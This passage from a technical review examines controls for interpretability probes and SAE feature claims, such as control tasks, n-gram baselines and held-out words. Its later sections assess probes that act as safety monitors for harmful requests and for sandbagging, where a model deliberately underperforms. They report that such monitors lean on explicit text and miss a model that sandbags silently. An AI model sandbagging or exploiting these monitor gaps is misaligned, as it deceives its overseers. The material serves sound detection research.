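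3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The test used the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
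|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it was much better at memorizing random labels. Its small lead may therefore come from its greater capacity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units improved selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, randomly switches off units during training. It lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

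Selectivity also affected how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. The linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Control accuracy differed more, at 65.2% for the second layer and 75.7% for the untrained network. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there probably relied more on context.

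The control task measures how much a probe can memorize when it has no alternative. The same probe may use other information on the real task, so a selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from grammar and the rest from memorized words. Even a selective probe can get most of its accuracy on the real task from word identity, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

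### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it a single label. The best possible "probe" for such a task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most frequent label for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and the most frequent label is right for 13% of them, its accuracy is

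1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4%

Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favors those that are bad at looking words up. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize probes for looking words up, since knowing words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every word in every sentence has a distinct activation, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. They recommend using the most accurate probe available and comparing it with one that receives only context-free word vectors.

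For English parts of speech, uncertainty about the label was 3.61 bits without any information about the word, 0.39 bits after a probe used the word's fastText vector and 0.23 bits after a probe used its BERT activation. BERT's use of context therefore removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. On this task, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context, BERT beat fastText in every language, but by no more than 12%.

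This comparison is more useful than selectivity for detecting surface-token leakage, because it shows how well a probe can predict the real labels from words alone. It does not measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues consider that the more important question, but they offer no measure of it.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that random labels measure only the probe. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a set of vectors, placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself produce the label. They ran all three on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. The table shows accuracy in percent.

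| Method | GPT-2, real labels | GPT-2, control labels | Reset copy, real labels | Reset copy, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell by between 13 and 67 points on the reset copy of GPT-2, so it depends on the model as well as the probe. The two ways of judging a probe also gave conflicting results for prompting. It had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.80, but it learned the least from the reset copy, where its accuracy on real labels barely exceeded the 12.58% from always choosing the most common label. However, the reset copy may not be a fair test of prompting, since random weights also scramble the vectors that the method trains.

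Control accuracy evidently depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations. Hewitt and Liang relied on this to compare layers, using the same probe design throughout and attributing the differences to the layers. Researchers can therefore use selectivity to compare several probes on one set of activations, or one probe on several sets. If both the probe and the activations change, a difference in selectivity has no clear meaning.

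Later papers sometimes describe the control task differently. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as assigning random labels to inputs. If each example gets its own random label, the same word appears with many labels and the probe has nothing consistent to memorize. That control can reveal a faulty test procedure, but not leakage from words. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Shuffling the training labels reduced its accuracy to 10.6%, about the same as guessing, but a classifier that saw only the words in each text reached 54.6%.

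A control can also assign random labels according to a surface property other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave each position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, because probes could have used an activation's position.

### An n-gram classifier on the same split

An n-gram classifier counts sequences of n consecutive words, called n-grams, in each text and learns which of them predict the label, without using the model's activations. Many researchers weight the counts with TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words that occur in most of the texts. The classifier needs the same training examples, test examples and labels as the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest text-only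 baseline, and reports the difference between the two.

A probe can be very accurate and still only slightly outperform a classifier trained on the text alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. On two datasets, a TF-IDF classifier trained on Gemma 3's responses reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, and the probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1, the classifier reached 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher.

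The difference is larger when a label depends on how words combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), activations predicted whether a text was positive or negative with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. The paper attributes the difference to sarcasm and to negation, such as "not bad". The TF-IDF classifier also counted pairs of words, so it could have learned that phrase, but it would miss a "not" several words before the adjective.

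An n-gram classifier can also be too weak a baseline. It starts with no information about which words are related, so it needs many examples. In the same paper, its AUROC for toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 training labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. On a small dataset, a probe could beat it without using context, simply because related words already have similar embeddings. Training a second probe on the embeddings tests for this. In the emotion study, such a probe scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, so most of the main probe's lead came from later layers.

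Probes need a separate baseline that uses only response length. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with several other predictors in five scenarios. In a scenario that changed the persona in the conversation, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the four model families tested, only Mistral's probe did better than length.

A text-only baseline should be limited to surface features. The text determines the activations, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe, for instance by running the same language model. If a probe beats an n-gram classifier, it uses more than short word sequences. A probe may fail to beat one even when the activations contain more, because the words alone may be enough to predict the label in that dataset.

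### Words held out of training

A probe cannot have memorized the label of a word it never saw in training, so researchers can check for memorization by dividing the vocabulary into training words and test words before dividing the examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses a split in which no word or token type appears in both the training and test sets, and argues that this makes a control task unnecessary.

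The split should treat forms of the same word as one word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) studies relations between pairs of words, such as "body" and "leg". If that pair is in the training set, no test pair may contain "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". A pair with one training word and one test word has to be discarded. The split changes with each round of cross-validation, so a pair discarded in one round may be usable in another.

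Researchers can hold out the words most likely to reveal the label, though not every word in whole sentences, because words like "the" and "how" occur everywhere. XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too readily, contains groups of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) kept each group together, so that no probe was tested on a group it had trained on.

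Near-copies of an example also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that stores two versions of each example, one in which the supplied text conflicts with what the model has learned and one in which it doesn't. When a random split separated the two versions, a probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe had apparently learned to recognize each text and gave its near-copy the same label, although the correct label was the opposite. Keeping both versions together raised accuracy to 0.56.

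Holding out words prevents a probe from memorizing them, but the probe can still generalize between words with similar embeddings. A probe trained on "murder" may recognize "kill" without any information from context. Testing a probe on the embeddings, with the same words held out, shows how well it can generalize this way.

### Random word sets matched for frequency and length

Words with similar meanings may also have similar frequencies, lengths or spellings. If animal names tend to be short and uncommon, a probe could separate them from other words without using their meaning. A researcher can test this by training the same probe on random sets of words that match the animal names in frequency and length. If the probe uses meaning, it should detect the animal names more easily than the random sets.

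*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row of numbers per token, and probes were trained to tell from a row whether its token belonged to one of 35 categories, such as animals, in the dictionary database WordNet. These probes take the model's weights as input rather than its activations, so context has no effect, but the control works the same way.

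For each category, they drew 20 random sets of tokens with similar frequency, number of characters and row length. They also matched capitalization and whether the token began with a space. They trained a probe on each set and used the 95th percentile of the 20 scores as the threshold for that category. One further control predicted the category from these surface properties alone, and another shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties.

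In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before training, roughly what guessing would give (0.5), to 0.874 at the end. The 95th-percentile thresholds from the random sets and shuffled labels had a median of about 0.60. After 1,000 training steps, all 35 categories exceeded their thresholds, whereas only about two would by chance. Frequency and length therefore don't explain the result.

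The random sets did not control for another surface cue, because they would contain few variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog". Of the test tokens that belonged to a category, 37% had such a variant in the training data. When He, Shen and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and 34 of the 35 categories still exceeded the original thresholds. The exception was a category of nouns for relations, with 24 tokens from 14 words. Its accuracy fell to exactly 0.5, so all of its earlier success had come from variants.

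A similar control is possible for probes on whole prompts. To check a probe that detects harmful requests, a researcher could choose random words that are as common and as long as the alarming words in those requests, label each prompt by whether it contains any of the random words, and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe is as accurate as the original, detecting a list of words would be enough to produce the reported score.

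### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined whether probes that seem to detect harmful requests really respond to harm. They trained classifiers on last-layer activations at the last token from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests, so anything that distinguished the two datasets also predicted the label.

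The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on harmful requests from datasets they had not seen. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the probes were systematically classifying these requests as harmless. Probes on first-layer activations, where the last token has had only one chance to gather information from the rest of the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate within a dataset. A high score on these datasets evidently requires very little processing.

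Wang and colleagues also trained n-gram classifiers on the same splits. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as the probes, with accuracies ranging from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly above 0.95.

Equal accuracy does not prove that a probe and an n-gram classifier use the same cues. If harmful and harmless requests differ in both wording and meaning, one classifier can use the wording and the other the meaning, and both will score well. Two classifiers that are each right 98% of the time must agree on at least 96% of the examples, whatever cues they use. Comparing their errors is more informative. If the errors were independent, both classifiers would be wrong on only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the examples. A much larger overlap would suggest shared cues, although some examples may be mislabeled or difficult.

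A better comparison would test both classifiers on data in which wording and meaning disagree. Wang and colleagues tested the probes this way, but not the n-gram classifiers. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for all of these texts is harmless, but the probes flagged most of them as harmful in 20 of 24 combinations of model and datasets. Their accuracy in those 20 was below 30%, and as low as 8%.

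GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless texts to remove the original sentence patterns. The table shows accuracy for probes whose harmless training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The harmful requests came from AdvBench or HarmBench.

| Model | Dataset | Original harmful requests (%) | Harmless, same pattern (%) | Harmless, paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
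| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The meaning was harmless both before and after paraphrasing, so the recovery must come from the change in wording. This is much stronger evidence of leakage than the n-gram scores, but it doesn't identify the exact cue. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb", and some of its sentences are odd. Similar spelling or odd phrasing may have contributed to the false alarms, and the paraphrases would probably have removed both.

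Alarming words caused false alarms too. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the probes flagged between 40% and 80% as harmful.

The models could recognize harm much better than the probes suggested. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, they were 96.5% to 100% accurate on each of four datasets. As with prompt format, the probes' reliance on wording does not mean the models lack the concept of harm.

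Later studies with stricter tests found that probes can do more than match words. On XSTest, with the alarming words held out by group, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On an outside dataset, the probes of Li, Yang and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for TF-IDF. These probes evidently use information that word counts miss, but Tsatsos's results show that they still respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

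Poor performance on a new dataset does not prove leakage. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a study by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts dropped 8 to 16 points of AUROC on unseen datasets. Fomin identified SAE features that acted as dataset shortcuts, but found that they did not cause the drop.

### Text that states the answer

Sometimes the input or the model's output directly states what a probe is supposed to detect. For example, researchers studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, may tell the model in the system prompt to answer incorrectly. A probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction.

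A few tokens can be enough for a probe to separate two sets of texts perfectly. Suppose a probe averages its scores over the 200 tokens in each text. If a ten-token instruction scores 2 at every token and everything else scores 0, texts with the instruction average 0.1 and texts without it average 0. The AUROC is 1, although 95% of the positions contain no signal. Without the ten tokens, every text scores 0 and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

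*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measures this effect for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out textual evidence, such as system prompts and written reasoning that reveal the behavior, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. For models trained to show a behavior without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

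The sandbagging probes were therefore no better than guessing when the text contained no statement of the behavior. The activations may still have contained some sign of it. Training a model to sandbag silently may also change how it represents what it is doing, so a probe trained on explicit statements may detect the wrong feature.

Researchers can exclude text from the analysis in two ways, which test different things. They can leave the text in the input and ignore the activations at its positions, but attention heads may already have copied its content to later positions. Deleting the text and running the model again prevents this, but it can also change the model's behavior, since a model that isn't told to sandbag may not do so.

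Deleting words can also introduce a new difference between the classes. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for detecting malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when researchers removed highly predictive words. Chance is 0.5, so a score that low means the probe nearly always ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones, and the edited texts must still have differed in a way that affected it. The result shows that the probe depended strongly on the removed words, but it does not show that removing them eliminated every difference between the classes.

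Whether a probe should have access to text that states the answer depends on its purpose. A safety monitor should use such text, for example when a model writes that it will give a wrong answer on purpose. But a classifier that reads only the text can use it as well, so the probe is worth adding only if it catches cases that the classifier misses. A fair comparison gives the probe and the classifier the same text, filtered or unfiltered.

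The evidence a monitor relies on must also be available when the monitor is in use. A system prompt that orders sandbagging makes it easy to produce test cases, but a model that began to sandbag without instructions would have no such prompt. A score that depends on the prompt is a poor guide to how well the monitor would detect that model.

An instruction in the prompt is not sufficient evidence of an internal state, such as an intention to sandbag. When a model is told to answer incorrectly, its activations probably contain information about the instruction whether or not the model follows it. Testing for the internal state requires cases in which the instruction is the same but the model behaves differently.

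Li, Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for harmful requests. They trained a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether the model's response would be safe, as judged by other language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.983 on all requests and 0.973 on harmful ones alone. Recognizing that a request is harmful cannot explain the second figure, because every request in that group is harmful. Wording could still explain it, since a model may refuse some kinds of harmful request more reliably than others. An n-gram classifier trained only on the harmful requests would show how much of the 0.973 comes from their wording.

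## Testing claims that a feature, neuron or head carries a concept

A probe can use the whole activation, while concept localization is the narrower claim that one SAE feature, neuron or attention head carries the concept. Researchers often base this claim on a component that responds more strongly to texts with the concept than to texts without it. Those texts usually differ in wording too, so the component may be responding to words. Four tests help to tell whether it responds to the concept or the wording.

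| Test | Example for a supposed "reasoning" feature | Result if the feature responds to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the associated tokens where the concept is absent | Add "wait" to a weather report | The response rises |
| Reword a text where the concept is present | Keep the argument but remove "wait" | The response falls |
| Change the format | Turn an open question into multiple choice | The response changes |
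| Intervene on the component | Amplify the feature while the model writes | The model writes "wait" more often |

Inserting, rewording and reformatting show what a component responds to. An intervention shows whether the component affects the model's output.

### Inserting tokens where the concept is absent

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that a common selection method would label as reasoning features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took 1,000 excerpts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's strongest response in every excerpt. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the standardized difference between a feature's averages in the two sets, and kept the top 100.

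They did this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine seven model and layer pairs with two reasoning datasets, one of hard math problems and one of general questions. Six more use other models, and two use other ways of ranking the features.

The selected features separated reasoning from web text, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations. But a feature for reasoning in general should appear in the top 100 for both mathematics and general questions, and in the Gemma 3 models those two lists shared only 11 to 32 features.

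The insertion test has four steps.

1. For each feature, find the tokens and short token sequences to which it responds most strongly in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into web text. One version puts three tokens at the start, another spreads them through the excerpt, and another uses them to replace random words. There are eight versions, some of which insert two- or three-token sequences.
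3. Compare the feature's responses to 500 altered and 500 unaltered excerpts.
4. Classify the feature by the largest d from any version.

The table gives the classes and the percentage of features in each across the 14 main configurations. The third column converts d into the probability that a random altered excerpt gets a stronger response than a random unaltered one. The conversion assumes normally distributed responses, so it is only a rough guide for SAE features.

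| Class | Cohen's d | Probability | Features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 or more | 23 to 66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 6 to 16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 14 to 25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | Below 0.56 | 10 to 55 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the features responded to inserted tokens, a range that combines the first three classes. Without the weak effects, the range is 29% to 75%. The weak effects are probably not due to chance, since a d of 0.2 with 500 excerpts in each group gives a p-value of about 0.002. But an effect that small hardly supports calling a feature a word detector.

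The range also covers only the main configurations. In two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the features responded, but only 1% to 8% had a large effect. With the alternative rankings, 95% and 96% responded.

A response to a token does not show that the feature responds to nothing else. Suppose a feature has a response of 2 to the word "wait" and a further 6 when the writer is really reconsidering a step. Inserting "wait" into web text raises the response from 0 to 2, which could be a large effect by Cohen's d, although three quarters of the response to real reasoning comes from something else. A more informative measure is the fraction of the difference between web text and reasoning that the inserted tokens reproduce:

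(altered − unaltered) / (reasoning − unaltered)

In the example this is 2 / 8, or 25%. Ma and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate it for one layer of Gemma-3-12B.

| Summary of responses | Unaltered web text | Altered web text | Reasoning | Fraction reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 416.5 | 549.8 | 558.3 | 94% |
| Median | 26.2 | 68.5 | 144.2 | 36% |

They conclude from the means that inserting tokens raises the responses to the level of real reasoning. But the means are far above the medians, so a few very strong features must dominate them, and the median better describes a typical feature. This configuration also had the fewest features that responded to tokens of the 14 main configurations, so the fraction may be higher in others.

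Some features may respond to the oddness of an excerpt that starts with three stray tokens, and the comparison with unaltered text does not rule this out. In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features. Inserting equally common tokens that have no association with the feature would provide a token-matched baseline.

### Why sparsity can favor a cue

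Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to cues. In their model, every activation from reasoning text contains a cue of size a in one direction, plus variation of typical size b spread randomly over n other directions. The cue stands for a recurring word such as "wait", and the variation for the many ways of wording an argument. An SAE with one feature for each direction gives that feature the value z that minimizes

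(x − z)² + λ|z|

where x is the amount of the activation in that direction and λ sets the penalty on large values. The solution moves x toward zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The feature for the cue has the value 0.8, so it keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. The variation has a typical size of 1/√n in each direction. With 4 directions, this is 0.5, and the SAE keeps about half of the variation's squared length. With 25 directions, it keeps about 15%. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.2, and the SAE keeps only about 1% of the variation's squared length, compared with 64% of the cue's, even though the two are equally large.

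The result assumes that all reasoning texts share only the cue, with their other variation averaging to zero. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The argument explains how an SAE could miss reasoning spread over many directions, but it does not show whether models represent reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for their experiments and leave open the possibility that many features together represent reasoning.

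### Rewording text where the concept is present

A second test covered features that did not respond to inserted tokens, up to 20 from each configuration. The language model Gemini 3 Pro received the excerpts and tokens to which a feature responded most strongly and proposed a description of what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote candidate counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning or paraphrases of a reasoning excerpt. Text without reasoning succeeded if it produced more than half of the feature's strongest response to reasoning text, and a paraphrase succeeded if it produced less than 5% of that response. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had succeeded.

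Gemini classified none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them, in Gemma-3-4B, activated on phrases such as "I need to" and "I should", and activated strongly on a text that began "First, I need to determine the correct time to set this alarm clock". A calculation of how to divide 17 candies between two children was among its strongest examples, but the feature did not activate on a reworded version.

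These examples are good evidence that the feature depends on first-person phrasing. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't track reasoning, because working out how to set a clock arguably involves reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed the reasoning along with the wording. In one original excerpt, the writer considers which areas of AI have advanced recently. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so even a feature that tracked reasoning should not activate on it.

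The test also had no positive control. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly might fail. Running the same test on features with uncontroversial labels, such as one for French text, would show how often it rejects a good label.

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't require a language model to write examples. The method uses gradients to measure how much each token in the text so far influences a feature's response, then computes the entropy of those influences. The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens share it equally. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy 73% to 84% of the time. High entropy shows that a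 feature draws on many tokens, but not that it represents something abstract, since a feature that counted line breaks would also have high entropy.

Groups of features may carry meaning even when single features do not. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the sets of features active in Gemma-3-27B for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and reports that the sets overlap even though the texts differ in script and wording. This supports the idea that SAE features encode meaning, but it does not identify which feature encodes which meaning.

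### Keeping the word and changing its sense

Words with two senses allow a more natural version of the insertion test, because such a word can appear in an ordinary sentence without the concept. Ait Hou and Hwa applied this test to individual neurons and SAE features. For each word, they calculated Cohen's d between a neuron's responses to the two senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if d was above 2, and sense-blind if d was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. In GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective at any layer.

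Without using the sense labels, they also identified form detectors, the neurons that respond most consistently and specifically to one word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. This supports the view that many neurons respond to the word "bank" rather than to either of its meanings.

Probes on the different groups of neurons also seem to support it, but one score suggests a problem with the test. The probes identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons and 41.9% from sense-blind ones, while guessing between two senses should give about 50%. If the researchers chose the sense-blind neurons using the same sentences they tested the probes on, the averages for the two senses would be almost equal. Leaving out one sentence for testing would then move its own sense's average slightly away from it, so the probe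 would tend to choose the other sense. Choosing neurons this way would also inflate the score of the sense-selective ones.

A test on Wikipedia sentences gave a smaller difference. In GPT-2, a classifier identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy using sense-selective neurons, 88.3% using all neurons and 83.6% using sense-blind neurons. Restricting the classifier to selective neurons added 1.5 percentage points over using all neurons.

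Ait Hou and Hwa counted an SAE feature as active for a word if it responded in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the active features blended the senses, meaning they responded to both with a d below 0.5. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features had nearly the same percentages.

These percentages apply only to features that are active for words with several senses. They are also imprecise because each sense had only about ten sentences. With so few, a feature whose true d is 0.8 would have a measured d below 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

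A feature can also be insensitive to a word's sense without detecting the word's form. One GPT-2 feature was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label describes it as detecting intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa rightly reject the label but conclude that the feature encodes word form, which is unlikely for a feature that responds to so many different words. It may respond to something common to many sentences, such as position or sentence structure. The 18% to 36% is therefore an upper limit on the share of features that detect word forms.

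To correct measures of polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to unrelated concepts, they subtract an estimate of the word effect from each form detector's score:

adjusted score = original score − R_lex × average score in the layer

Other neurons keep their original scores. In GPT-2, the correction removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. Of the reclassified neurons, 93% to 94% were sense-blind. The effect is modest partly because the correction covered only the top 50 form detectors for each word, about 1.6% of the neurons in a layer. The correction also requires sense labels, which most texts don't have.

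### Changing the format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looks for concepts in attention heads, using prompts that show a relation through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The study used seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

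They chose heads in two ways. The first, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. They broke the relation in a prompt by mismatching the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". They then copied in a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Summing the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector.

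The second method was RSA. For each head, they correlated the similarity matrix of its outputs with a table that assigns 1 to pairs with the same relation and 0 to all others. They then added up the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations and called the result a concept vector.

Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts gave nearly perpendicular function vectors for the same relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by relation, though those from the same type of question still had an average cosine of 0.55. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of Llama models, found that concept vectors for one relation had an average cosine of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice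 prompts. It found no such consistency for "previous" and "next", so the method does not produce invariant vectors for every concept.

The table shows how many top heads the two methods shared. The last column gives the number expected by chance among the top 100.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
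| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Among the top 100 heads by each method, the overlap is about three to seven times what would be expected by chance, so a head that ranks high by one method is more likely than others to rank high by the other. Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets as largely disjoint. This is true of the top five heads by each method, but two random sets of five would almost never overlap either.

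The RSA score can overstate invariance because a third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format. A head could score 0.54 by grouping prompts perfectly by relation within each format, even if it showed no similarity between formats. Using only pairs from different formats would prevent this. The similarity matrices show that the chosen heads do group prompts across formats, so the problem affects the scores more than the conclusion.

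Recurring words may cause leakage. All the formats draw on the same pool of word pairs, and the French and Spanish prompts use translations of those pairs. For categories and for causes and effects, the pool has about 1,000 pairs. Two open-ended prompts with six pairs each would share a pair only about 4% of the time, but category names such as "fruit" probably recur much more often.

A more serious concern is that prompts for the same relation often contain the same kinds of word. English prompts about the past tense, whether open-ended or multiple choice, contain many verbs ending in "-ed". A head that responds to such endings would group these prompts without representing the relation. The mismatched prompts would make a good control because they contain the same kinds of word without the relation. If the concept vectors still grouped them by their original relation, the grouping would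 come from the words.

The heads' scores may also be too high because Opiełka and colleagues used all 1,050 prompts both to rank the heads and to measure the similarity they reported for the top-ranked heads. Picking the best few of several thousand heads favors those that happen to suit these relations and formats. Ranking the heads on five relations and testing them on the other two would give a fairer estimate.

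### Intervening on the component

Steering experiments can show whether the grouping extends to new prompts. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations, then added a vector for the first relation to the residual stream. One prompt mixed antonyms with translations and had "salty" as the query. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and gave the beginning of the French translation a higher probability. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

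| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French function vector promotes what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice one promotes the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Concept vectors have much the same effect whichever format they come from. The pattern is similar for other relations, though concept vectors generally have smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. These prompts were not used to choose the heads, so the results on them are better evidence of invariance than the RSA scores.

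Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Patching from one format into another found none of the top five concept-vector heads, but it found one to four of the top five function-vector heads. The heads that represent a relation most consistently are therefore not the ones that most affect whether the model carries it out. A researcher who used only patching to locate the concept would have found heads whose outputs also depend on format.

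An intervention can also affect behavior without showing what the component represents. Amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to recheck its work. Lin and colleagues amplified different groups of features in a reasoning model. Amplifying high-entropy features raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for low-entropy features and 3.6 for random ones. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on which features they chose. In Vasson and colleagues' study of variable roles, removing role features likewise had no clear advantage over removing random ones.

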